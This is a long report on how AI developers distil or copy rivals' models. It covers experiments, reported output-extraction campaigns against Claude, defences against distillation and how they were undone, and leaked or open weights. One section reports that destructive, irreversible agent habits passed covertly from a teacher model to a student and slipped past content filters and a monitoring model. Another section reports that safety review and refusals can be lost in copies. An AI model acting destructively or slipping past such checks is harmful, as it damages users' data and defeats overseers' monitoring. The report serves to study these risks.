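Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a dataset of reasoning traces. In each, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and tested it in mathematics, programming and science. Training on traces from QwQ-32B gave higher scores than training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, although R1 itself scores higher than QwQ-32B on the tests.

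In other experiments too, a teacher's own score was a poor guide to how well it taught. *Beyond Imitation* found that small students could not continue many correct solutions, so a stronger teacher's reasoning may be too hard for them to follow. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that students gained more from small teachers that wrote out their reasoning than from larger, more accurate ones that did not. In science, however, *CoT-Evo* (2025) found that the two most capable teachers it compared, R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, produced the most useful data. Scientific problems depend more on facts, which a weaker teacher may not know.

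Guha and colleagues got better results from one or two good sources of questions than from a mixture of eight or sixteen. Asking the teacher each question 16 times enlarged a dataset effectively, but none of their many methods for removing wrong answers helped significantly. Over four generations of datasets, which grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million, a 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 12.7% to 53.3%. The last version beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points over 12 tests.

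This rise came from a combination of more data, better questions and, in the last generation, a different teacher. Still, it shows that two developers with access to similar outputs can get very different results from them. Part of the gain from distillation depends on knowing what to ask, and Guha and colleagues have published much of that knowledge. A leader also cannot stop distillation just by keeping its best model private, at least in mathematics and programming, because weaker models can be good teachers.

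### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI used models distilled from R1 to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation saves. It estimated that without distillation, a developer would need several times more compute to match these models on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. These estimates differ too much for either to be a good guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked at models with a broader range of skills.

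Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger models, and their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

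Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. The evidence mixes savings in tokens with savings in parameters, and neither converts directly into compute. OpenAI could also use its own models' full output probabilities, which its customers cannot. Epoch AI's essay assumes that the models distilled from R1 were trained on full probabilities too, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning them on generated text, so they are more relevant to a rival with ordinary API access than the essay implies.

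The essay gives four reasons for caution:

- Small students cannot hold everything a large teacher knows. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities.
- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so the scores can exaggerate their general ability. OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task requires recalling facts.
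- Leaders can reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.
- Reasoning well in many different environments usually takes large-scale RL, so a follower still has to build environments and run the training.

The amount of teacher data need not be an obstacle. Four billion tokens were enough to train the models distilled from R1, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that one Chinese developer collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. It is harder to obtain a good base model and to carry out the reinforcement learning that follows distillation.

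### Unsafe habits and lost refusals

A student model may also pick up habits that neither developer intended to pass on. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete things, using 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file, an account or a record. They then had this teacher model write plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files, and discarded every plan that contained a word or tool connected with deletion. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

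On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the teacher's terse style, which made students commit to an action at once. To measure that effect, the researchers trained a second teacher on the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, so most of the increase came from the first teacher's habit of choosing destructive actions.

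The habit caused damage when the researchers let the models act in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the control student. The student performed about as well as the original on general tests, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

A second model checked the filtered plans for destructive intent and removed only one of 1,200, and the habit did not weaken. Dang and colleagues could not determine how the habit passed to the student. The original filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of the remaining plans may have carried information. But the habit also transferred with larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

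These averages hide large differences between training runs. Three students trained in the same way chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. The effect was also weaker when teacher and student came from different model families, as they usually would if a rival copied a leading developer's model. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three students became safer than the model it started from. Nearly all students obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. A teacher that misbehaved only after a trigger phrase did not pass this habit on, but the teacher itself had learned the habit less strongly.

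There is less direct evidence about refusals. Libon and colleagues report that leading providers regard distillation as a national-security risk partly because the copies may lack their teachers' safeguards, but they do not test this. The warning is worth taking seriously partly because some safeguards are not part of the model. DeepSeek's service sends suspicious conversations to a second model for review. On DeepSeek's own safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without this review and 8.5% with it. When the questions used tricks to get around the model's safeguards, the rates were 85.9% without review and 4.3% with it.

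A rival that trains on a model's answers does not get the review system that protects the service. The student is also unlikely to learn when to refuse if its developer asks the teacher only about mathematics and programming. The base model may already have learned to refuse some requests, but the experiments on mathematics do not measure how much of this survives distillation.

### Defences that alter a model's outputs

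Providers can try to make a model's answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. Allouah and colleagues tested two such defences on GSM8K. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher towards wording that should be less useful for training a student. Product of experts, their own method, needs less compute and blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. They tested each defence first against a student trained directly on the defended answers, and then against one whose developer adapted to the defence.

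| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adapted student | Time to generate an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

The defences lowered the adapted student's accuracy by only five to seven points, about as much as they lowered the teacher's. Libon and colleagues similarly found that an attacker could undo most of antidistillation sampling's effect with slightly more resources or access than the original tests assumed. Both studies give providers good reason not to rely on these defences alone, but they used small models and mathematics problems, so they do not show how well such defences would protect a large model's skill at long programming tasks.

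The protection makes the service worse for every customer, since the provider can't be sure who intends to train a student. Answers arrive more slowly and contain more mistakes, so customers sometimes have to ask again. Some defences also damage the reasoning that customers use to check an answer. Allouah and colleagues examined data from a third method, which rewrites traces after the model produces them. Its developers reported that it cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% without making the teacher less accurate. But the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two.

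## Records of large-scale distillation and the dispute over their effect

Rivals have collected far more output from leading models than published distillation experiments used. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which can examine the traffic to its Claude models, and from US government agencies. All the companies they accuse are Chinese. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so any use of Claude by these companies breaks its rules, whatever they do with the answers.

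### The reported volumes

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI complained to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later Anthropic made a similar complaint in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

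Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted examples of Claude coding and using software tools. In a much smaller campaign, DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning, had it grade answers against lists of criteria, and asked it for inoffensive replacements for answers on politically sensitive subjects. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

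In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic sent the letter to two US senators ahead of a hearing on AI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

By September those figures were out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives new counts for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and adds Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi. Anthropic also accuses the AI company SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, but gives no count. The table compares each count with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models.

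| Company | Period | Exchanges | Multiple of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | 13 million | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 36 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 189 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 29 |
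| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 15 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding their totals would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic used the same method both times, at least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges took place after 5 June. Anthropic may also have later found accounts that it had missed when it wrote the letter.

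Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who describes distillation as widely used across the industry and the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's technology. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared. After the US government accused Moonshot in July, China rejected the claims and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

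### Exchanges and training examples

Most of these companies made more than enough requests to build a dataset as large as the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July. Alibaba, at its peak of nearly 3 million a day, would have reached 800,000 in less than seven hours.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, made a similar comparison in February in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two companies together. Olmo 3's SFT dataset had about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought making it ten times larger would be reasonable. He concluded that this much data could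 meaningfully improve a model's post-training. His judgement of DeepSeek does not hold for the company's later activity, since its count of exchanges for two weeks in July is 80 times higher.

Many exchanges may amount to only one training example, because a model working as an agent usually takes many steps, and each step can be a separate request that repeats everything before it. If Anthropic counts every request and an average session has 50 of them, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges come to 460,000 sessions, fewer than the number of examples used to train R1's students. Nobody has published the real average, so the multiples in the table could overstate the amount of distinct training material many times over.

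Some of the traffic also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training, but the customers would have needed answers anyway. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, which used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

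Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This fits the public experiments, in which 920 traces greatly improved a strong base model at competition mathematics. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This second finding matters more for safety, because a developer could acquire such abilities without seeking them. Anthropic gives no figures for either result and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

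Given these volumes, the larger collectors cannot argue that they took too little data to matter, but the volumes do not show how much a model near the frontier can gain from such data.

### The argument that distillation is central

In their September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

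The agencies infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The companies spread their requests over many providers, tried to collect the best abilities of each model, and built systems to check the quality of what they received. The advisory says that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, though its summary gives no figure for either. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted.

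The companies seem to have valued the data. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed of that switch suggests that MiniMax cared about the quality of the model it was distilling.

But a large effort is weak evidence of importance when it costs little. As Interconnects points out, a developer that has money but cannot get enough chips can still buy answers from someone else's model, paying only for what it uses. Such a developer would collect outputs at large scale even for a modest improvement, because it could not spend the same money on chips.

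A better argument starts from China's shortage of chips. Just Security, a website on law and national security, cites a US Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. It also reports the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the frontier with so much less compute. This view is easier to defend than the claim that distillation is "core", because it fits Epoch AI's rough estimate that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, and it allows that the followers' own research also contributes.

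### The argument that it mainly supplies a start

Nathan Lambert considers the effect smaller than the agencies do. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says distilled examples matter mostly in SFT and the late stages of pretraining, where they give a model its first habits of reasoning. A typical SFT dataset has about a million prompts. After that, the developer still faces what he describes as a long and strenuous process of generating and filtering more data, then improving the model with extensive RL.

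RL limits distillation because the model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute in RL, and the follower still has to pay for it. Lambert expects distilled examples to account for a smaller share of a model's ability as developers spend more on RL. He also doubts that a developer would use a rival's best model to grade attempts during RL, because it would cost too much and such grades are unreliable.

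Lambert adds that the strongest models are often not the best teachers, as the OpenThoughts experiments also showed. If an open-weight model is an equally good teacher, a developer cut off from Claude could download that model instead.

DeepSeek's experiments support parts of this argument. R1-Zero learned to reason by RL alone, so a strong base model can learn to reason without a teacher's traces. A weaker model benefits much more from those traces than from RL, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better at competition mathematics after training on R1's traces than after RL.

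A few thousand distilled examples can also have an effect out of proportion to their share of the training data. RL cannot teach a task that the model always fails, but if the examples let the model succeed occasionally, RL can then produce nearly all of the later improvement. Lambert similarly thinks distillation is probably very useful when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead.

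The records from September also indicate that Claude contributed to RL as well as SFT. According to Anthropic, Z.ai had Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, judge other models' outputs and filter training data. Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments and to work on architectures, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct programming environments from records of earlier sessions. Lambert himself says that good prompts with carefully designed environments are often the hardest thing to get, and Claude helped produce these.

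Much of this, though, is ordinary use of an AI assistant rather than distillation. An engineer who asks Claude to repair training software gets a better program but doesn't train a student model on Claude's answers. Other capable models, including some with downloadable weights, could do the same work. Counting all such use as distillation may overstate how central distillation is to the companies' models.

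### Which companies need the shortcut

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, sees distillation as a way to make up for a lack of data. He visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026. A researcher at one of them told him he loved Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That researcher's team had tried Chinese data vendors but found the quality poor. American developers can pay companies such as Mercor for expert reasoning, and Xu thinks some Chinese developers took Claude's reasoning because they could not buy anything as good at home.

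He expected independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to have the greatest need. Developers inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, could use data from their parent companies' other products. Xu noted at the time that Anthropic had not caught any developer of this kind.

Anthropic's later disclosures weaken that part of his argument, since the largest campaign it has found was Alibaba's. The case of Xiaomi suggests why the distinction failed. Xiaomi fed its own users' conversations and coding sessions into Claude and collected new answers. A company's users supply realistic questions but not expert answers, so having plenty of user data may make a strong teacher model more useful by giving the company more good questions to ask it.

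Xu also predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback. Building a data industry takes much less advanced technology than making cutting-edge chips, and Chinese suppliers would appear if developers were willing to pay. Investors' interest in Chinese data companies in late 2026 makes this plausible, but even a temporary setback can matter, because delaying a follower by a few months could double a lead that is only a few months long.

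### The dates for R1 and V3

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory names the models from which each company took data, and readers can check these claims against the models' release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a dated version as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after the period the agencies give. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o certainly existed when R1 appeared. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini", which may mean GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024.

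The list cannot be right for the original R1 and V3, but it may be right for later versions. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and kept improving the V3 series until the end of that year. The advisory is similarly loose about MiniMax. It names Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out that October and had several successors. The agencies probably used a model's name for its whole family. If so, their account of the extraction could be largely correct even though they named the wrong models.

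The mistake still matters because the original R1 matched o1, made DeepSeek famous, and has often been cited as proof that distillation works. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of obtaining o1's hidden reasoning, but the agencies' list does not include o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the listed models that clearly predate R1, did not write long reasoning traces, so DeepSeek could not have distilled that skill directly from them. It could have used them for other material, such as writing and factual answers. DeepSeek may have used models that the agencies left out, but the list does not support that.

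DeepSeek responded in appendices it added to *DeepSeek-R1*, saying that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models but says the team did not include them on purpose. The statement concerns pretraining, so it does not settle what DeepSeek used in later stages or in later models.

### Did Claude Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

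The agencies say more specifically that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already made a similar accusation on 22 July. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed to a lack of evidence. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation would mean that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in just 15 days.

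His sarcastic timeline leaves out Fable's first release. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, had to withdraw it on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. SemiAnalysis dates K3's launch to 16 July, and the difference from Xian's date may be due only to time zones. Moonshot therefore had 37 days between Fable's first release and K3's launch, and Fable was on sale for about 18 of them.

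At the rate Anthropic reports for DeepSeek in July, about 2.6 million exchanges could have been collected in three days. Using them would have been much harder. K3 is a very large model, and its pretraining must have been finished or nearly finished by early June. According to a set of research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot began post-training with SFT, then trained nine expert versions of the model by RL, and finally trained a single model to imitate all nine. SFT, the first stage, is the natural place to use a rival's reasoning traces.

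To use data from Fable's first three days, Moonshot would have had to clean it, repeat supervised fine-tuning and run all the later stages in less than five weeks. This is not impossible. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence needed 13.3 days of running time to post-train its flagship, which has about a seventh as many parameters as K3. Moonshot might also have added a small amount of Fable data near the end. But it would have had little reason to restart a nearly finished model for a teacher model that had just become unavailable. Lambert says Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3 or for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

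Anthropic's evidence does not support the agencies either. Its September report says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable model, and the only such case it describes is Z.ai's. Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, then gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The agencies' claim that K3 learned a significant amount from Fable is unlikely to be true unless they have information that Anthropic lacks or did not publish.

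Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude. Xian's reply deals only with Fable, but Opus was available throughout K3's development, and Anthropic says Moonshot built a system to extract Claude's reasoning and train on it. Experts told Shen that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, but that does not affect whether the output made K3 better.

K3's results, though close to Fable's, don't necessarily mean that it was distilled from Fable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and that only Fable 5 beat it on another. But a student model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds good data and RL of its own. Lambert thinks this once happened inside Anthropic, when a version of Claude Sonnet that had probably been distilled from Opus became the company's best model.

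Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own work. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company disclosed neither the training data nor the methods at launch. It credited the model's more efficient training to two changes in architecture, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. The architectural changes can hardly have come from Claude's answers, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's design and the answers do not reveal it. But a "data recipe" could include any amount of distilled text, so Moonshot's explanation and the accusation against it may both be partly true.

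### Why access logs cannot measure the effect

A provider's logs record what each account requested, when, and how many answers it received. They usually don't show which answers the rival kept, at what stage of training it used them, or what it would have used instead. A company that collected 20 million answers might discard most of them after a disappointing test, or it might base an important model on the best 10,000.

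Sometimes the logs contain more than that. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic may have seen parts of the training process. It also says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, the records establish that the data reached those models, but not how much worse Qwen 3.7 would have been without it.

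The same is true of models that call themselves Claude. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict text picks up phrases that appear often in its training text, including the teacher's name. Such a slip is a sign that Claude's outputs reached the training data, perhaps from public web pages, but it does not show how much they helped.

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the disputed data, and compare the results after RL:

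effect = score with the rival's outputs in SFT, after RL − score with the best substitute in SFT, after RL

A gain that is large after SFT might shrink once the model has had extensive RL, as Lambert expects. It might instead grow if the data let the model start learning tasks it would otherwise always fail. The comparison also needs a realistic substitute for Claude's data. A developer without Claude would use traces from an open-weight model, pay experts or select the best of its own model's attempts. If the substitute works nearly as well, access to Claude adds little, however useful the data look on their own.

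The accused companies are best placed to run this test, and may have done so before deciding what to collect. Anthropic could run a version on an open-weight base model. Its unpublished research on distillation sounds similar, and releasing those results would settle more of the dispute than counting more exchanges.

Another approach would be to track a rival after it loses access. If Moonshot fell further behind while a similar company that kept its access did not, distillation would be a likely reason. A single company's progress after a cut-off is much weaker evidence, because the company might have stored months of data or switched to another provider. When Z.ai gave up on Fable's hacking skills, it turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, so blocking one source did not stop the campaign.

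The first evidence of this kind doesn't show a slowdown. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns up to August, which the company says it disrupted. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and it was closer to the best proprietary models at its release than K3 had been. But Moonshot had also spent more compute on RL, and it could still have used the data it collected from May to July. Testing Moonshot's dependence on Claude would require a later model, trained after those data had lost their value, and good evidence that the company had not found another model to distill.

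## What developers have gained from open and leaked weights

What others have done with published weights is the best available evidence of what a thief would gain by stealing a closed model's weights. A developer cannot take back weights once others have them, although it can cut off a customer who copies its model's answers.

### What the file gives and what it leaves out

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it as often as they like, with no provider to refuse requests or keep logs. They can also fine-tune it or resume pretraining. Moonshot resumed pretraining from its own weights to make Kimi K2.5. According to NVIDIA, it trained the base version of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which roughly doubled the data the network had processed.

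The released files also show the architecture in detail. Raschka described the design of Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, partly by reading its configuration and code. He found, for example, an extra step that normalizes the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens).

The holder can also use the model as a teacher and record its probabilities for every token, which most APIs hide. This is cheap. TrustList's *Ergo* gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, the open-weight model Amazon released on 1 December 2026. At that price, the 4 billion tokens used to train R1's students would cost $12,000.

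The weights file does not include the recipe or the training data, although researchers have extracted fragments of the data from some models. Willison (2026) found the model card for Thinking Machines' Inkling unusually short and saw "almost nothing of interest" in its data documentation. Thinking Machines published parts of the recipe in its announcement, such as its choice of optimizers, but a thief who took only the weights would not get even that. A rival that wants a larger model, or one with a very different design, has to pretrain it.

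### The hardware to run a trillion-parameter model

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. All 1.1 trillion must fit in memory, because the next token may need different experts. TrustList lists three versions of the file, which store most of the parameters at 4, 8 or 16 bits each. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, allows about 15% more memory than the file size for running a model. It estimates that full fine-tuning takes about four times as much memory as running the model, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes about 1.5 times as much. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory. These figures give the following estimates.

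| Task | File size | Memory needed | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the 4-bit version | 626 GB | 720 GB | 1 |
| Run the 8-bit version | 1,170 GB | 1,350 GB | 2 |
| Run the 16-bit version | 2,220 GB | 2,550 GB | 3 |
| Fine-tune the 4-bit version with LoRA | 626 GB | 1,080 GB | 1 |
| Fine-tune the 16-bit version fully | 2,220 GB | 10,200 GB | 10 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, one server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A small company or a criminal group could afford that.

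Serving the public takes far more computing power. To give a million users 10,000 tokens each per day, a company has to generate about 116,000 tokens a second on average, and more at busy times. Downloading the weights also doesn't give a developer Amazon's speed. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 in a limited preview on its newest chips. Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), questions how easy the model will be to run elsewhere at first.

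One server is enough for a research team or a group of hackers to use a stolen model, so a shortage of compute would limit a thief's business much more than its ability to misuse the model.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two best-known leaks both involved models behind the frontier. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make an assistant, Alpaca, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

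Academics could get LLaMA from Meta, so Alpaca shows the value of having the weights rather than the effect of the leak. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak therefore gave most people free access to such models less than five months early. The leak probably did little for the leading developers, since OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later.

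In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Only low-precision files had leaked, but hobbyists converted them into a format suited to fine-tuning and published their own variants. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, about four weeks later.

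No major developer is known to have built a product on either leaked model, but this is weak evidence about theft in general, because a developer could hide its use of a stolen model. Mensch said Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy. Watermarks can help identify unauthorized copies, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), fine-tuning, pruning and other changes can weaken or remove them.

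### Cursor's gains from Kimi's weights

The most detailed public record of a company building on another's weights comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and has since become Grok Build. In March 2026, it launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer noticed an internal identifier in the service's responses, and a Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

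Cursor then published its method in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on data that was mostly code, added a short round of SFT, and then trained the model by RL on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product. A later model, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights. The table combines the report's results with those on Cursor's product page, *Composer*.

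| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder tasks) | – | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

On CursorBench 3, Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and almost as high as GPT-5.4 (63.9%). But this comparison favours Composer, because the tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers and Cursor trained the model with the same tools that the test uses. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the gain was smaller but still large, at 11 to 14 points.

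Results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to software in several programming languages, are harder to interpret. Composer 2 scored almost nine points higher than Kimi did in Cursor's test, but less than one point higher than Kimi did in Moonshot's. Both companies tested the same Kimi weights, so the difference between their Kimi scores probably comes from the software around the model. A developer using another company's weights could raise the model's score substantially just by giving it better tools.

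Cursor also tested the effect of its continued pretraining separately. It trained three versions of a small Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same SFT and RL. The versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code also earned higher rewards after RL. This test is more convincing than a comparison of finished products because only the amount of continued pretraining varied.

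### How much Cursor had to add

Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson attributed about a quarter of Composer 2 to the Kimi base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a share of pretraining, while Particle.news reports it as a share of all training compute. The Particle.news version fits better with Cursor's later statement that its own additional training used 85% of Composer 2.5's compute.

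Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If Cursor counts compute in the same way, these shares imply that it added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. The latter is nearly six times what Moonshot used for the final training of Kimi K2.5.

By this calculation, the free weights saved Cursor only about 15% of the compute used to build Composer 2.5. The time and know-how they saved were probably more important. Cursor did not have to learn to pretrain a trillion-parameter model, or pay for the experiments and failed runs that usually come first. It launched Composer 2 about two months after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5.

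Cursor still needed considerable skill to use the weights, and a less capable developer could have gained much less from them. Its RL run used GPUs in three regions of the world. Its systems could start more than 500 virtual computers a second in each cluster, so that the model could practise on real software. When its engineers tried a faster, approximate form of arithmetic with one number format, training broke down after about a hundred steps.

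For Composer 2.5, Cursor generated 25 times as many synthetic tasks and added a new training method, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Where the model had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint and recorded how the model's token probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. An ordinary API customer could not do this because it requires the full probabilities and the ability to change the weights.

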